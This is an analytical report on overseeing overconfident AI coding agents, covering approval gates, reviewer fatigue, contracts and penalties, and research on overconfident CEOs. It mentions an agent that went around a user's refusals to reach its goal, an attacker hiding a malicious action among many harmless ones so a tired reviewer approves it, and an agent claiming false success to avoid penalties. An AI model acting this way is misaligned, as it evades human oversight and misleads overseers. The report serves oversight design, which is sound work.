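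The researchers put an error in every task they used for this comparison, so the saving applies to tasks that contain one. On a task without errors, extra checks only add time. The model also takes only time into account, and it assumes that people can recognise a wrong result and that one error spoils all the work after it. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

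The success rates for such a schedule should come from records, not from an overconfident agent. In the cooking game, each of the 16 steps succeeded 93% of the time, so about 31% of tasks would finish without an error. An agent that believed the rate was 98% would expect 72% of tasks to finish without an error and would schedule too few checks.

### When more requests make the reviewer less reliable

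So far, a reviewer has caught the same share of mistakes however many requests arrive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. In this model, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, and the catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request. It is 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65.

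Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a cut-off to the simulated reviewer. The next table shows the share of dangerous actions that went ahead, either because the program didn't send them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that went ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that went ahead when all were sent |
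|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Once the reviewer is past capacity, each additional request lowers their chance of catching each later dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until their reliability reaches its minimum. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come, one more request causes the reviewer to miss 0.4 more of them on average. The request is therefore worth making only if the action it covers has at least a 40% chance of being dangerous, and a tired reviewer may still miss that action.

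An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a cautious program sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one had a 40% chance of approval. With a program that sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had used about 100 harmless actions.

The study uses real risk scores, but it models reviewer fatigue with a curve whose shape Turan chose, and that shape guarantees that too many requests eventually do harm. Turan was also the only person to label the 125 actions, and deliberately picked hard cases, so 83 of them count as dangerous. Three language models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately on the labels. The results therefore show how a tiring reviewer could make more escalation less safe, but a firm can't use them to work out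 how many requests its own staff can handle.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

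The decline supports the general idea behind Turan's curve. But Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, while most of these testers missed the command even early on, so reducing the number of requests may not be enough. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less at stake than a firm's engineers would. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote.

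An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding a routine approval request after the classifier would have caught about 5% of its misses.

### How people decide on permission requests

Developers tend to describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they may be less careful than they reported.

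In the same survey, about 77% of respondents looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when the request was unexpected. Almost all were comfortable giving agents read-only access. This is another reason to have agents ask permission only for consequential actions.

Letting people write the rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer actions that went too far than case-by-case approval or another model did. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask me", then approved most of these actions when asked.

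A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and reached its goal another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A gate should let the reviewer distinguish "don't run this command" from "don't do this at all".

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They warn that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who rarely do the work themselves may lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their expertise. To preserve expertise, a firm could have its engineers keep making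 some repairs themselves.

### Several agents and one person

Agents also need people to answer questions, for example about a detail missing from their instructions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on one person for answers. Each agent can search its records for the missing detail, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

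Suppose an agent has asked its question and has no other work to do. While the person is unavailable, it should keep searching as long as

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer from the person costs 1 and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods and the expected total cost of asking is 3. A search costs 0.1, so searching is worthwhile while the chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3%. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the detail, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent should therefore give up after five failed searches. An agent that overestimated the 60% as 90% would give up only after seven.

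An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. It may also find the answer before anyone replies and withdraw the question. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it is working.

The best order for answering agents' questions depends on all their tasks together. In another example, task A is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its detail probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Now add a task C whose detail only the person can supply. The person should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its detail in the records, leaving the person free for C. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated for each task separately can always give the right order.

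The proposed method is based on how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules, and 0.07% more than the best possible policy. These results assume that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know their chances of finding an answer. Agents that overrate their chances would search too long and ask too late, so estimates of those chances should also come from records.

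### What developers and regulators do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require users to approve every action by default. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. This contrast suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

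In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It treats discarding changes as more serious if nobody has saved them, and uploading code as more serious if the destination is public. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

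Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that using the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approvals with monitoring, although the interruption rate does not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

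The same study estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through Anthropic's API were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and a particular firm's figure may differ. If the estimate is roughly right, requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce about eight requests per 1,000 actions.

International guidance from 2026 recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, instead of deciding in advance how much freedom it gets. The more damage a mistake could do, the more evidence the firm needs. If a reviewer checks n actions and finds no mistakes, the firm can be 95% confident that reviews catch a mistake in fewer than about 3/n of cases. If a mistake costs w, each review then saves less than 3w/n on average. The firm can stop reviewing every action once that is less than the cost of a review, v, which happens when n exceeds 3w/v. With the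 earlier costs, this takes 150 clean reviews for merging a patch, but 15,000 for deleting a customer database.

This calculation shows only that the reviews aren't worth their cost. An inattentive reviewer would also find no mistakes, so the firm must first make sure that reviewers catch mistakes when they occur. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a firm shouldn't treat them as evidence that the agent is reliable.

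Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stop the system, override its output, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, the law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028. An agent that only repairs ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk.

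### A gate policy for one coding agent

Suppose a firm's agent attempts ten repairs a day and takes about 100 actions on each. If a person had to approve every action, they would get about 1,000 requests a day. The firm could use these gates instead.

| Stage or action | Gate |
|---|---|
| Reading files, editing a private copy of the code, running tests | None, but the firm keeps a log |
| Starting to edit | An engineer approves the plan |
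| Submitting a patch | The final version must pass tests that the agent did not write and cannot change |
| Merging the patch into the main code | An engineer reviews it, with the results of a bug-finding review |
| Deleting shared data, changing the production system, sending messages outside the firm | A classifier checks the action, then an engineer must approve it |
| Sending passwords or customer data outside the firm | The system always blocks it |

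A person gets ten requests a day to approve plans. If six patches pass the tests, they also review six merges. If 0.8% of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, those add eight requests, for a total of 24 a day. They check the plan first because an early misunderstanding wastes the most work. The agent can keep reading the code while it waits for approval.

The agent's confidence can be a reason to add a check but never to remove one. If its recalibrated confidence is below the delegation threshold, the agent hands the repair to an engineer. Even when its confidence is high, the agent can't skip the tests or delete anything without approval.

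Each approval request should state what the action will change, whether the firm can undo it, and how it serves the task. Engineers can refuse the action alone or the whole approach. If they refuse the approach, the agent must submit a new plan.

The firm should also measure how attentive its reviewers are. It can copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally replacing a request with a dangerous one that will not run even if someone approves it. For merges, it can submit a patch with a known fault. If engineers miss many of these, the firm should cut the number of requests, rotate the reviewers or make the requests clearer before it adds more gates.

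At six merges a day, the firm reaches 150 reviews after 25 working days. If the engineers have found no faults in the agent's patches and have caught most of the planted faults, the firm can start reviewing one merge in five, chosen at random. One fault in the agent's patches would raise the requirement to about 240 reviews. Engineers still fully review every patch to the login and payment systems, since a mistake there would cost far more than $1,000. The count restarts when the vendor changes the model or the firm gives the agent a new kind of repair. The firm keeps the gate on deleting shared data, because at eight irreversible actions a day it would need more than seven years to collect 15,000 clean reviews.

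## How should pay and penalties be set for an agent who is too optimistic?

A principal can restrict what an agent does with limits and approval gates, but can also change what the agent gains from success and loses from failure, which is how firms usually try to influence managers. These incentives affect overprecise agents differently from optimistic ones. It is also not obvious what would count as pay for an AI agent.

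### A bonus for an overprecise manager

Suppose a project costs $10 million and returns either $30 million or nothing, so the payoff σ in the model by Gervais and colleagues is 3 times the investment. The prior chance of success, φ, is 0.3, so investing without more information loses $1 million on average. The manager receives a private signal that is good 30% of the time. His skill, a, is 0.2, which makes the true chance of success 44% after a good signal and 24% after a bad one. Investing only after a good signal earns the firm $960,000 on average.

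The firm can't see the signal, so it can base pay only on what happens. The manager gets nothing if the project fails, safe pay S if he doesn't invest, and S plus a bonus B if the project succeeds. He is risk-averse and values each dollar of bonus at only 1 − r dollars. With r = 0.3, that is 70 cents. If he believes the chance of success is p, he invests when

p[S + (1 − r)B] ≥ S, which means B/S ≥ (1 − p) / (p(1 − r)).

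The bonus must be large enough that a manager invests after good news, but not so large that he also invests after bad news. For a calibrated manager, it must be between 1.82 and 4.52 times safe pay.

If the manager overrates his skill by b = 0.2, he believes the chance of success is 58% after good news and 18% after bad news. This overprecision makes good projects look less risky to him, which offsets his caution, so the smallest bonus that works falls to 1.03 times safe pay. It also makes bad projects look worse, so the largest bonus that works rises to 6.51 times safe pay.

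The manager must also expect the contract to be worth at least as much as his best offer elsewhere, say $100,000. The next table shows the firm's cheapest contract under the paper's formulas, in thousands of dollars. The last column uses accurate beliefs in place of the manager's but keeps his dislike of risk.

| Overconfidence (b) | Safe pay | Bonus | Average cost to the firm | Value the manager expects | Value he really gets |
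|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 182 | 107 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 103 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 419 | 89 | 100 | 72 |

If the manager is mildly overconfident, the firm keeps the safe pay and cuts the bonus. If he is extremely overconfident, it cuts the safe pay and relies on the bonus, because he overvalues the bonus so much that it becomes the cheaper way to hire him. A dollar of bonus costs the firm 13.2 cents on average, since it is paid only if good news and success both occur. The manager values that dollar at 12.2 cents when his overconfidence, b, is 0.2, and at 15.1 cents when b is 0.4. Safe pay also looks slightly better to him as b rises, but the bonus becomes the cheaper option at b ≈ 0.35. Beyond that point, the firm makes the bonus as large as it can without causing him to invest after bad news.

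In both cases, the firm gains from the manager's mistake, and he gets less than his other offer would have given him. Gervais and colleagues show that competition can change this. If two identical firms bid for the manager, he receives the whole $960,000 in expected pay. On correct beliefs, the resulting contract is worth about $896,000 to him if he is calibrated and $919,000 if b is 0.2, because more of his pay is then safe. At b = 0.4, it is worth only $780,000 to him, because the firms compete by offering the risky bonuses he overvalues.

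Overconfidence can also make a manager work harder. Suppose safe pay is $100,000, the bonus is $200,000, and the manager has to investigate the project to receive the signal. A calibrated manager would investigate only if the effort cost him less than about $1,700. An overconfident manager with b = 0.2 would investigate at a cost of up to about $11,800, because he overrates what he will learn. This effect doesn't depend on risk aversion.

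### The same bonus with an optimistic manager

Gervais and colleagues do not consider a manager who is optimistic rather than overprecise, so the comparison below extends their example. It adds 14 percentage points to the manager's estimate after either signal, which gives him the same belief after good news as the overprecise manager.

| Manager | Believed chance after good news | Believed chance after bad news | Smallest bonus that induces good investments | Largest bonus that avoids bad ones |
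|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 44% | 24% | 1.82 × safe pay | 4.52 × safe pay |
| Overprecise (b = 0.2) | 58% | 18% | 1.03 × safe pay | 6.51 × safe pay |
| Optimistic (+14 points) | 58% | 38% | 1.03 × safe pay | 2.33 × safe pay |

The lower limit on the bonus is the same for both biased managers, but the upper limit falls for the optimist. A bonus of three times safe pay would suit the calibrated manager and the overprecise one. At that bonus, the optimist would invest after every signal, turning the firm's average gain of $960,000 into a loss of $1 million before pay.

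In this respect, optimism resembles a taste for risk. A calibrated manager who liked risk enough to accept a bonus of 1.03 times safe pay would start making bad investments when the bonus reached 2.57 times safe pay, close to the optimist's limit. In a lecture, *Behavioral Issues*, Gervais (2019) stresses that overprecision differs from lower risk aversion because it also makes a manager more reluctant to invest after bad news.

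The firm can still set a bonus that works for the optimist if it knows how biased he is. If it doesn't, it can look for one that would also work for a calibrated manager. Such a bonus exists only if his optimism is less than 20 percentage points, which is the gap between the true chances after good news and after bad news.

The range of bonuses that work narrows further if the manager overrates bad projects more than good ones, as the firm's AI agent in the earlier table does with hard tasks. If he puts the chance of success at 58% after a good signal and 52% after a bad one, the bonus must be between 1.03 and 1.32 times safe pay. If he puts it at 58% after either signal, no bonus can make him invest in the good projects and avoid the bad ones, so pay can correct for a known bias only if he can still tell the projects apart.

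Optimism also weakens the case for relying on the manager's effort to investigate. With a bonus of twice safe pay, the optimist would investigate if it cost him less than about $6,200, a higher limit than the calibrated manager's. Above that cost, the calibrated manager doesn't invest in the project, while the optimist invests without investigating.

Pay therefore has to change when the bias changes. Gervais and colleagues warn that a manager whose bias grows during his career may make a series of impulsive acquisitions if his contract stays the same.

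### Optimism about effort

The manager's pay may also have to make him work harder at the project itself. De la Rosa (2007), in *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard*, separates two beliefs that matter for this. A project succeeds with probability q without effort and q + v with it. The agent believes these probabilities are q̃ and q̃ + ṽ. If effort costs the agent c, the agent makes the effort only when

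ṽ × (utility of pay after success − utility of pay after failure) ≥ c.

The agent's belief about the base chance, q̃, does not appear in this condition. An agent that overrates what effort adds needs a smaller bonus, which de la Rosa calls the incentive effect. But an agent that overrates the final chance of success would give up more pay after failure in exchange for pay after success. The firm thinks it will pay the bonus less often than the agent expects, so it is willing to offer a larger one. De la Rosa calls this the wager effect, since the two sides are in effect betting against each other.

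This invented example shows when each effect matters. Effort raises the true chance of success from 30% to 50%. The agent's utility is the logarithm of its pay, minus 0.1 if it makes the effort. The firm wants the agent to make the effort.

| Chance of success the agent believes in, without and with effort | Smallest ratio of success pay to failure pay that induces effort | Ratio in the best contract |
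|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% (calibrated) | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 30% and 55% | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 30% and 70% | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| 60% and 70% | 2.72 | 2.72 |

In the second row, slight optimism about effort lets the firm offer flatter pay. In the third, the agent is so optimistic that the wager effect dominates, and the contract rewards success much more than is needed to induce effort. The agent in the last row expects the same 70% chance of success but thinks that effort adds little, so it will work only for a large reward. De la Rosa compares this agent to someone who believes he has the Midas touch.

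An agent's excessive optimism is hard to detect from pay alone, as a case at Continental Airlines shows. In 1995, the airline offered every hourly employee $65 for each month in which it ranked among the top five for punctuality, and this small bonus had notable results. De la Rosa suggests that employees may have overrated what their own effort could achieve. Knez and Simester, who studied the case, attribute the success mainly to employees monitoring one another.

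The experiments described earlier measured how likely AI agents thought they were to succeed, not how much they thought another test or a second attempt would help, so we can't tell from their high estimates which row of the table they belong in. For an agent in the last row, a larger reward for success would be a poor substitute for compulsory tests.

### Contracts when the agent's beliefs are unknown

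So far, the firm has known exactly what the agent believes. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), the principal learns this from the agent's choices. The agent works through a task in several steps with a wrong model of what each action leads to, while the principal knows the true probabilities. For each action she might want, she finds the payments that would get the agent to choose it, given the agent's beliefs, at the lowest expected cost to her under the true probabilities.

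In simulations with randomly drawn rewards and costs, the principal promised an overly optimistic agent more in total than she would have promised one with correct beliefs, but paid out less. The agent expected more than it received. As in the model by Gervais and colleagues, the principal profited from outcomes that the agent wrongly thought likely.

To learn the agent's beliefs, the principal starts with a list of models the agent might hold. She picks one at random, weighted by how likely each seems, and offers the contract that would be best if the agent held that model. She then updates the odds after seeing what the agent does. She learns about the agent's beliefs only from its choices, because the results of its actions follow the true probabilities whatever it believes.

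The method assumes the principal knows how likely each action is to succeed, which is often what she most needs to find out. A firm with good records of an AI agent's results could estimate these probabilities better than one trying a new kind of task.

An agent may also learn from its results and still never reach the truth, because the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) studies such an agent under a fixed contract. The agent adopts whichever belief it considers possible that best fits the results it has seen, then acts on that belief, but its actions determine which results it sees. The share of times it chooses each action converges when it has two possible actions, but may not when it has three or more.

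Li and Oikonomou also show that a slight error in the agent's beliefs can greatly reduce what the best contract earns the principal. In the single-firm case of Gervais and colleagues' model, by contrast, the firm's value always rises with the manager's overconfidence. A principal shouldn't assume that a small bias does little harm, or that she can exploit it.

### Does an AI agent have caution to offset?

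Overprecision helped in the first example partly because the manager was too cautious. This benefit disappears if r is zero. Any saving on pay then equals what the manager loses by overvaluing his contract, and the firm switches to the risky bonus if he is even slightly overconfident. A firm cannot make this saving with an AI agent that receives no pay.

The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment were risk-averse, but newer ones may not be. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 guaranteed tokens, GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.3, and GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral. By the definition above, r is about 0.3 to 0.4 for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the later two models.

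Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other recent models, and the value it placed on the same gamble varied by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers presented it. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. But many recent models showed almost no risk aversion, so the results give a principal no reason to hope that an agent's optimism will cancel out its caution.

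### What corresponds to pay?

A manager knows his contract before he acts and cares about the money. Three arrangements for AI agents partly resemble a manager's pay contract: the rewards a developer uses in training, the payoffs a user states in a prompt, and the contract with the company that supplies the agent.

**Training rewards** have the most direct effect on an agent's behaviour, although they are not wages the agent collects. A training program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers often give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised the average confidence of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

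Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, penalized wrong answers and scored "I don't know" as 0. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties and tested them on difficult mathematics problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
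| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

The penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers per 100 problems and only one right answer. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers but also about 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right one does good. The model did better than random refusals at that rate, which would have left about 7.5% of answers wrong.

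Training can improve a model's ability to choose which questions to answer, because it gives the model many results to learn from as well as a penalty. A firm that buys a finished model usually can't do this itself. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to follow the penalty stated in its prompt, but its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. Other methods, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), also reward accurate confidence. The design of the reward matters, because *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some schemes that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence.

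A user can tell an agent in a prompt how many points it will gain or lose, but cannot assume that it will act accordingly. A typical prompt, from *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), gives the points for a correct answer, an incorrect one and a refusal, then tells the model to score as high as possible. When Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties of up to 100 points, 11 leading models of the time typically refused less than 1% of questions.

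The wording of the instructions can matter more than the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right.

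Larger models sometimes do better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues refused more often as the threshold rose, but at high thresholds they still scored worse than they would have by refusing every question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini usually chose correctly when it was given the costs, an accuracy signal and room to reason. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which language models playing economic games responded to contracts and to whether others could observe them.

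A principal can test whether a stated payoff affects an agent's choices by changing the payoff and seeing whether the choices change. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this response, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can depend on it.

The company that supplies an agent can respond to ordinary financial incentives. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) consider a supplier that privately chooses which model to use and how much text it may generate. If the customer pays by the amount of text, the supplier profits from needlessly long reasoning or from secretly using a cheaper model. In their alternative, the supplier receives a share α of the result's value.

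Suppose the cheap model can achieve a quality of at most 60 and the better one, which costs more to run, at most 90. With invented costs, the paper's formulas predict that a supplier who gets a 20% share will use the cheap model. Quality is then 48, and the customer keeps 38.4. At a share of about 42%, the supplier switches to the better model. Quality jumps to about 70 and the customer keeps 41.2, even though she gives up a larger share. In Sreenivas and Larson's simulations, which were based on real open models, customers and suppliers that learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contracts.

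The supplier in the example knows how good each model is. But if it wrongly believed that the cheap model could reach a quality of 75, it would keep using that model even when paid the full value of the result. The customer would do better to name the required model in the contract, or show the supplier the cheap model's past results, than to raise the supplier's share.

### Why penalties do not correct beliefs

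An agent that maximises its expected score multiplies how likely it thinks failure is by how bad failure would be. A larger penalty raises only the second quantity, so it can make the agent decline more tasks without making its estimates more accurate.

This is still useful if the principal knows the bias. In the earlier example, human handling cost 1 and a failure cost 2.5, so delegating a task saved 1 if the agent succeeded and lost 1.5 if it failed. If the firm gives the agent these true figures, it will accept every task. Raising the penalty from 1.5 to 5 would raise the agent's cut-off for accepting a task from 60% to 83%. The agent would then keep only the tasks it marks 95%, which are the right ones to delegate. It would still believe that 95% of them will succeed, when the true rate is 80%.

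Any penalty between 4 and 19 would have this effect, as long as the agent responds to payoffs. A penalty above 19 would make it decline everything.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100. Neither the models' confidence nor their refusals changed much. The researchers then used the models' stated confidence to decide which questions they should refuse, applying the correct cut-off for each penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below the zero it would have earned by refusing every question, because the cut-offs were correct for accurate probabilities and the models' probabilities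 were too high.

Penalties have the least effect when the agent is most confident. An agent that is 100% confident expects never to be penalized, however large the penalty is. Qwen 3.7 Max was almost this confident in the design experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues, so a larger penalty would have given it hardly any reason to decline a part or check it again. The principal would need to use past results to correct the agent's confidence or require an outside test. The penalty should also depend on an outside test, because an agent that reports its own failures could avoid the penalty by claiming success.

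## What has been learned from overconfident chief executives?

Shareholders face the same difficulty with a chief executive who sincerely overrates his projects. Paying him in shares gives him a reason to want the projects to succeed, but it doesn't correct his belief that they will. Malmendier and Tate point out that such an executive may invest badly even when his interests match the shareholders' perfectly. Economists have used data on large American companies to estimate how much damage this overconfidence does and to test whether boards, laws or pay can limit it.

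### Inferring beliefs from stock options

Researchers can ask an AI agent how confident it is before every task. They rarely have records of executives' confidence, so Malmendier and Tate infer it from what executives do with their own money.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a company share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the grant date. If that price is $100 and the share rises to $167, the option is 67% "in the money", and the executive can make $67 by exercising it and selling the share. Executives' options typically last ten years and can be exercised in full after four or five.

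An investor with a diversified portfolio usually has no reason to exercise an option early. An executive does, because his job and much of his wealth depend on his company, and he can't reduce that risk by selling his options or betting against the company. A cautious executive should exercise his options once the share price has risen enough. For an option in its fifth year, Malmendier and Tate put that threshold at 67%, assuming moderate risk aversion and about two thirds of the executive's wealth in company stock. An executive who keeps holding after that presumably expects the price to keep rising under his leadership.

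They applied three versions of this idea to 477 large firms between 1980 and 1994.

| Measure | The executive counts as overconfident if he | Executives classified as overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | at least twice keeps options that are more than 67% in the money in their fifth year | 58 of 113 |
| Longholder | ever keeps an option until its last year | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | buys more company stock than he sells in most of his first five years in the sample | 97 of 158 |

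The three versions often classify the same chief executive differently. The correlation between Longholder and Holder 67 is 0.25, and Net Buyer is almost unrelated to either. Malmendier and Tate conclude that all three capture the same trait, but with correlations this low, each must also reflect many other things.

The measures are meant to detect overestimation of one's own ability. They are poorly suited to detecting overprecision, because an overprecise executive underestimates how much the share price could move. Options are worth more when prices move more, so he would undervalue his options and have less reason to hold them.

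### Why investment follows cash

Malmendier and Tate model an executive who overrates the return on new investment by a fraction Δ. If investing I returns R(I), he believes it will return (1 + Δ)R(I). An executive who estimates returns accurately invests until one more dollar returns one dollar, so R′(I) = 1. The overconfident executive wants to continue until R′(I) = 1/(1 + Δ), which would mean funding projects that lose money.

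How much an overconfident chief executive spends depends on where the money comes from. Using a dollar of the firm's own cash costs the firm a dollar, but raising a dollar by selling new shares seems to him to cost more, because he thinks the firm is worth more than investors will pay. He believes the new shareholders would get their stake too cheaply, at the expense of the existing ones.

The next table applies the model to an invented firm. Investing $I million returns $20√I million. The firm has other assets worth $200 million and can't borrow. The overconfident executive overestimates returns by 20%.

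| Cash in the firm | Accurate executive invests | Overconfident executive invests |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $113 million |
| $50 million | $100 million | $115 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $117 million |
| $130 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| $144 million or more | $100 million | $144 million |

With $100 million in cash, the overconfident executive believes each further dollar from new shareholders would cost the existing ones about $1.10, so he sells only $17 million of shares. With between $118 million and $144 million in cash, he sells no shares and invests all of it.

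The data fit this pattern. Malmendier and Tate compared executives whose options had passed the 67% threshold at least twice, allowing for firm size, investment opportunities and other characteristics. For each extra dollar of cash flow, firms run by late exercisers invested about 23 cents more than the other firms, or 17 cents more after also allowing for differences between industries. With the Longholder measure, the effect was significant only in the fifth of firms that most needed to raise money from shareholders, where it was about 50 cents.

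These results don't show that the extra investments were bad. In a variant of the model, an executive who overrates his existing assets more than his new projects invests too little, yet his investment still rises with cash. To find out whether overconfident executives waste money, researchers need to measure how good the executives' projects are.

### Acquisitions and inventions

Acquisitions provide one, because the buyer's share price reacts as soon as it announces a deal. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) studied 394 of the same large firms with a slightly stricter Longholder measure, which requires the option to be at least 40% in the money at the start of its last year. Overconfident executives made an acquisition in 108 of 662 firm-years (16%), and the others did so in 343 of 3,249 (11%), so the odds of an acquisition were 1.65 times as high for overconfident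 executives.

The difference also appears between executives of the same firm. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane never held an option until its last year and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some of his options that long and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

Over the three days around the announcement of an acquisition, the buyer's shares fell relative to the market by an average of 0.90% if its chief executive was overconfident and 0.12% if he was not. The gap grew from 0.78 to about 1.1 percentage points after Malmendier and Tate controlled for the type of deal and the executive's stake in the firm. Buyers' shareholders lost $4.39 billion around these announcements, and Malmendier and Tate attribute $2.15 billion of that to the roughly 11% of executives they classify as overconfident.

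The share-price reaction to a bid was worst, at −1.6%, for executives who had already held an option until its last year. Malmendier and Tate suggest that investors discount an executive's bids once he has revealed his overconfidence. If so, part of the fall reflects investors' opinion of the executive rather than the merits of the deal.

Overconfident chief executives had 2.5 times the odds of other chief executives of buying a firm outside their own industry, and 1.7 times the odds of buying one within it. The ratio was 2.0 in firms with plenty of cash and 1.6 in others. The model predicts more acquisitions where cash is plentiful, but neither difference is statistically significant.

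The findings on innovation are more favorable. Hirshleifer and colleagues studied American firms from 1993 to 2003 and found that those with overconfident executives spent more on research and obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The patent results held even for a given amount of research spending, so higher spending alone does not explain them. These firms had more volatile share prices, but there was no sign of lower sales, profitability or market value.

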